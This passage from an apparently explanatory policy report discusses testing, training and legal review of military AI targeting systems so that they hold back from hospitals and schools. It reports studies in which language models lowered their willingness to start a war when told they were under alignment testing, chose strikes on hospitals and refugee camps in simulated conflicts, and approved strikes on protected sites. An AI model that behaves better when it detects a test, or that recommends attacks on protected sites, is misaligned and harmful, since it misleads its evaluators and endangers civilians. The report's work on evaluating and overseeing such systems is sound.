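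The defence bill for 2027 could narrow this gap. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the two versions. The House bill would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The Senate bill covers AI used in targeting and would require that commanders be able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force. It would also have personnel practise questioning and overriding the software's output, and set up a repository of failures. But the Senate bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

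Just Security found that the Senate proposals behind these provisions did not systematically require the military to assess likely civilian harm before deploying an AI system, or address investigations after a strike. The proposals also barely cover early target development, where the Minab error began. None of the provisions Just Security describes would block an expired record. A separate clause in the Senate committee's bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon releases its Minab investigation (Amnesty International USA, *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed*, 2026). According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the full Senate had not yet passed the committee's version. Negotiators still had to agree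 on a common text.

In a 2019 paper on machine learning, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepted that decision-support systems could help people follow the law by giving them better information. But it wants people to keep control over decisions that endanger lives, and to make them at human speed. Expiry dates and pauses are practical ways of doing that. The ICRC's demands on autonomous weapons are stricter. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an article on its law blog, calls for a treaty that would ban those designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. One limit the ICRC has proposed since 2021 would let the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. Such a weapon could attack a tank, but not a warehouse or school that counts as a target only because of who is using it.

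UN talks in Geneva have discussed similar limits on the targets, area and duration of autonomous attacks. They do not cover software that recommends targets to people, so they leave out most of the systems involved in recent strikes. The UN gave more specific advice on protected sites in 2016, when, as Devitt and colleagues note, the Secretary-General recommended that states map medical staff, vehicles and buildings, update the information regularly and coordinate with medical groups in real time. Following the recommendation would improve the records, but it is not binding and does not specify what a targeting system should do when an aim point matches a record.

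## Testing and training for reliable deference

An armed force could adopt all seven design rules and still not know how often its system lets a hospital through as a target. To find out, it has to put protected sites on a test target list and count how many are still there after all the checks. Its staff also need practice working with software that is sometimes wrong.

### What to measure

Three numbers describe how well a system defers:

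- *Miss rate:* the share of protected sites in the test that pass every check as something that may be attacked.
- *False-hold rate:* the share of lawful targets that the system withholds.
- *Halt time:* the time from the first warning to the end of the attack.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can hide a high miss rate because protected sites are rare on a target list. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are schools, a program that approves everything is 98 per cent accurate and misses all 20. A program that catches 18 of the schools and wrongly holds 40 lawful targets is 95.8 per cent accurate. A force that bought software on accuracy alone would choose the first program. Testers have to report the miss rate together with the false-hold rate, because a program that holds every target never misses a school.

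The halt time depends on when the clock starts. At Kunduz, 19 minutes passed between the first call and the end of the firing, but much less may have passed after the ground commander understood what was happening. For the patients, the time from the first call is what matters. An average can also hide a disastrous delay. If nine attacks stop within two minutes and a tenth takes half an hour, the average is under five minutes.

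### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a system goes through n tests with protected sites and misses none. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

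| Protected sites tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A claim that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 protected sites therefore needs about 3,000 protected test cases if the system misses none of them, and about 4,700 if it misses one. Lawful targets do not count towards these totals. With the mix in the earlier example, testers would need 150,000 cases to get 3,000 schools, so they should add protected sites on purpose.

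A limit of one miss in 1,000 is reasonable given how long target lists can be. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If 2 per cent of a list that long were protected sites (an illustrative figure), there would be 260 of them. A miss rate of 1 in 100 would lead to two or three strikes on those sites. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of any such strike would be a little under one in four.

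The bound fails if the cases are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases are 100 pictures each of 30 hospitals. A detector that recognises a hospital in one picture will probably recognise it in the next, so the extra pictures add little. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of cases:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of pictures per hospital, and ρ measures how similar the results for one hospital are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are equivalent to about 59 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 30.

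Removing near-copies helps only partly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions on US military rules, excludes 21 draft questions whose wording was too close to that of others. Questions with different wording can still test the same rule, just as photographs of different schools can show the same standard government design.

Running the same scenario many times does not solve the problem either. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. They warn that independence is doubtful for AI agents because they work through a task in several steps, each of which depends on the one before. An agent that remembers earlier runs also changes from one run to the next.

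Testers can run 3,000 automated cases, since school registers contain many thousands of real sites. Live exercises with crews and aircraft are far too expensive to run that many times. Sixty live exercises without a miss would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent, so they are better suited to finding unexpected failures than to proving that failures are rare.

### A test programme for the whole chain

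A detector might find 99 per cent of schools, and the force could still bomb one because nobody ran the detector or the alert never reached the pilot. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical scores for a system and its modules may not match its performance in operations. A useful test therefore begins with the intelligence record and ends when the crew fires or stops. Testers can plant faults based on the ways protection has been lost before:

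| Planted fault | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | List a school under its old code as a barracks | The software withholds it until someone checks current evidence |
| Missing list | Remove the no-strike list from an aircraft before take-off | The weapon does not release, and the crew asks headquarters to check the aim point |
| Broken data link | Add a new clinic to the list and cut the link before the update reaches the crew | Headquarters notices and warns the crew by radio |
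| Conflicting sources | Supply three copies of an old military record and one new report of a clinic | The software holds the target and shows the reviewer the conflict |
| Unmarked hospital | Use a hospital with no emblem and no entry on the list | The recheck finds it on a public map or in recent images |
| Suspected misuse | Report a command post in a marked hospital, truthfully in half of the cases | A person looks for current evidence and arranges a warning before approving anything |
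| Late warning | Have a clinic telephone after the first weapon lands | The attack stops within a set time |

Each fault in a test needs a lawful counterpart, such as a barracks whose record is equally old but still correct. Otherwise a system could pass by holding every target with an old record, and the test would not measure how long lawful targets stay on hold.

Tests should also combine faults, since several occurred together at Kunduz. Seven faults can occur singly, in 21 pairs or in 35 groups of three, which makes 63 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 cases evenly over them, each combination gets about 48. A run with no failures would support the claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the whole mixture, but only below about 6 per cent for any single combination.

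The staff should not know which targets are planted, and the software should not be able to tell either. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 language models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each of the 32 scenarios was repeated ten times with and without an extra sentence announcing a test of alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average from about 21 to 7. Every model's score fell, one of them from 27 to almost zero. The models mainly gave less weight to the chance of winning, and did not clearly give more weight to civilian casualties.

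Chupilkin does not treat this as evidence of deception, and a question about starting a war is very different from checking a target list. The cue was also unusually blunt. Even so, a force that labels its test files "law-of-war compliance test" could get better results in testing than in operations. Testers should make planted records look like ordinary work and run them on a copy of the system that has no connection to real weapons.

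The Pentagon has procedures for some of this. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the 2026 defence act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. But Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's bill would give that office more to test.

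In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues doubt that current methods can support broad promises about such systems, because test results are only weakly linked to behaviour in the field, but they think narrower claims are possible. For protected sites, a narrow claim might be that the system missed none of 3,000 fixed hospitals in two named countries when using records less than a year old. That claim would not cover field hospitals or a third country.

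### Retesting after each change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A new model obviously needs retesting, but a new data feed, a different threshold or a move to another region can matter just as much. Compressing a model to run on weaker hardware can also matter, though a force might easily class it as a technical detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed three small models in *WARBENCH*, a test of language models on simulated tactical decisions. The share of decisions in which one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, complied with the law of war fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

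At ten seconds per case, 3,000 automated cases take a little over eight hours, so a force could run the whole set overnight. It should compare the old and new versions case by case. If the new version finds ten basement clinics that the old one missed but fails to identify ten schools that the old one found, the miss rate stays the same despite the new failures on schools.

If testers reuse the same cases, developers will fix the ones that failed, and passing them will then be little evidence of how the system handles other cases. Testers should keep some cases secret and regularly replace a portion of the set. A smaller check may be enough for routine data updates. The force could keep a few dozen invented clinics in the test copy and confirm after every update that each one still triggers a hold. This would catch an import that had dropped the column for protected status.

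Some systems change without any update. Richard and colleagues describe one that keeps its inferences from earlier shifts and passes them to the next officer together with the actual observations. Its behaviour can drift while its version number stays the same, so a rule that requires retesting only after a declared change would never apply. They suggest that test evidence should have expiry conditions and a named owner, much as the rule for target records gives each record a date.

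### What published evaluations have found

Three evaluations of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, give very different impressions of it. Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 requests that plainly violated the law of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent.

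Johns and colleagues asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, and GPT-4o was among the best at 95.4. Each question had three options, so guessing would get about a third right, and some questions, such as one about a general's financial disclosure form, had nothing to do with targeting. Refusals counted as failures, which makes sense for a planning tool because a commander who asks whether a strike is lawful needs an answer.

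*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models by having them act in simulated conflicts rather than answer questions. In each of 90 conflicts, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. GPT-4o struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about a third of its 30 conflicts. Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in 16.7 per cent of its conflicts and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

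These percentages depend heavily on the design. Six countries choosing three actions over 14 turns make up to 252 choices per conflict, and the models averaged between 0.9 and 3.5 civilian strikes, or roughly 0.4 to 1.4 per cent of the maximum. A longer game would have produced more conflicts with at least one civilian strike. Drinkall also acknowledges that the menu, half of which consisted of strikes, may have encouraged aggression. A sensible planning system would not offer "refugee camp" as an option. Still, a model that refuses to help bomb a hospital when asked outright may choose to bomb one when it is one of thirty options on a menu.

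*WARBENCH* comes closest to testing whether models recognise protected status. Li and colleagues gave nine models 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945 and had them draft a plan for each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied, and the other large models at 76 to 89 per cent. The three small models complied at 31 to 39 per cent, and often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status. Models that named the relevant constraint usually respected it, so most violations seem to have occurred because the model did not notice the constraint.

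Strikes on protected sites made up 27 per cent of all violations, but this is not a miss rate because it is a share of violations rather than of protected sites. Even a perfect score on 136 scenarios would leave an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the failure rate. Another weakness is that the three language models that judged the plans, using checklists from military lawyers, were also among the nine under test. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts 89 per cent of the time on average, against 71 per cent without them.

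The test with conflicting reports is the most relevant to Minab. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the information with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for military decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 out of 1. Removing the same share lowered it only to 0.74. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict instead of becoming more cautious. When an analyst's note contradicts an official code, a model should take the conflict into account and become more cautious.

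Turning on the models' built-in reasoning mode raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that a one-line instruction to list the legal constraints first could bring a similar benefit with little effort. The instruction is worth trying, but they did not test it.

None of these evaluations tested Maven or any other system in service. They used general-purpose models without military databases, no-strike lists or human reviewers, any of which could improve or worsen the results. Written scenarios usually include the clue that a site is protected, but the planners' record for the Minab school did not, so a model could apply the law correctly to that record and still recommend the strike.

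### Training the models

A realistic mix of buildings contains few hospitals or schools, so a detector trained on one can score well even if it misses them. Developers can add more protected examples or count each missed one as, say, 99 ordinary errors. Both methods raise the detector's estimates of how likely a building is to be protected, so developers then have to recalibrate those estimates on a realistic mix. The extra examples should include difficult cases that civilian datasets tend to leave out, such as converted barracks, tents, damaged buildings and thermal images taken at night.

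No armed force appears to have published how many hospitals and schools its training images contain, or where those buildings are. A military detector would probably lose accuracy in countries it wasn't trained on, as UNICEF's school detectors did, so developers should keep entire countries out of the training set and test on those. If they split the images at random, pictures of the same city can end up in both the training and test sets and make the detector look more accurate than it is.

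Testers also need to report results separately for each region and type of site. If a detector misses 1 per cent of 900 hospitals in one region and 20 per cent of 100 in another, its overall miss rate of 2.9 per cent hides the much higher miss rate in the second region. Language models may also need separate testing of this kind. In Drinkall's simulations, Gemini 2.5 chose dual-use targets, such as power stations and ports, 1.8 times as often in a Middle Eastern setting as in the South China Sea, though most other regional differences were too small to be conclusive.

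### Training people

Training exercises should include wrong recommendations so that reviewers practise catching them. The exercises could follow the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. Reviewers would record what they think a building is, then see the software's score and decide whether to change their minds. Instructors would know which scores were wrong, so they could measure how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong score. Some exercises should give no alert for a protected site, to test whether reviewers assume that no alert means a check was completed.

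Planted errors also show whether operators check recommendations before approving them. A 99 per cent approval rate could mean that the software is excellent or that operators have stopped checking. If instructors plant 50 protected sites among 1,000 recommended targets and the unit approves 990, it has approved at least 40 protected sites. For daily work, where nobody knows the right answers, Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why.

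People need to practise stopping an attack as well. A junior analyst may hesitate to interrupt a general's operation, so exercises should have junior staff call the halt and should time how long the attack takes to stop. Telephone calls before the Belgrade bombing were misunderstood, and a fixed phrase such as "hold, possible protected site" would be harder to misunderstand. Commanders also have to accept mistaken halts made in good faith, or analysts will stop speaking up.

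### Article 36 and the duty to verify the system

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* reports that some states wanted an international body to make this determination, but few supported the proposal, so each state reviews its own weapons. According to JUSTICE, the United States follows a review procedure although it has not joined the Protocol, while Israel does not follow one.

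Whether the review duty covers decision-support software is unsettled. A program that recommends targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The case for including it is that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and that software which shapes what a force attacks can affect civilians more than a new type of bomb. But maps and spreadsheets also shape targeting, so the duty needs a limit. A workable one might be to review software that classifies, ranks or recommends targets. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, sets out three broader options for governments: add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach.

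Even if the duty applies, a verdict of lawful or unlawful would achieve little. A user who checks the data can use almost any targeting software lawfully, so a reviewer could approve it without learning how often it fails to identify a school. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, takes the more useful view that commanders also learn from reviews how they can use AI lawfully. An approval could then, for example, limit use to regions where the force has tested the software and set a maximum age for its records. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on practice with cyber weapons, which also change after their first approval, for guidance on when a learning system needs a new review.

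Natali Gbele, a legal researcher in Munich, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that the duty to verify targets under Article 57 includes verifying the system that helps to select them. Commanders who attack from a distance have to rely on intelligence, but they remain responsible for assessing its reliability. If software filters and classifies that intelligence, they must assess the software's reliability too. This argument avoids the dispute over what counts as a means of warfare, and the duty would bind the United States because it is also customary law.

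Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in stages. This indirectly suggests that checking only the final choice may be too late. However, the paper is about autonomous weapons, where no person reviews each target.

An armed force can test software before a campaign, and reading the result takes minutes, so a commander's inability to test it mid-campaign is a weak objection to Gbele's argument. A stronger objection is that a commander who checks every target against fresh, independent evidence has verified it, however poor the software is. The argument therefore seems right to the extent that people rely on the system. Staff who spend an hour on each target may need to know little about the software's miss rate, but staff who spend a minute are relying on the software for most of the verification.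 They can hardly claim to have done everything feasible if nobody has measured how often it misses a hospital.
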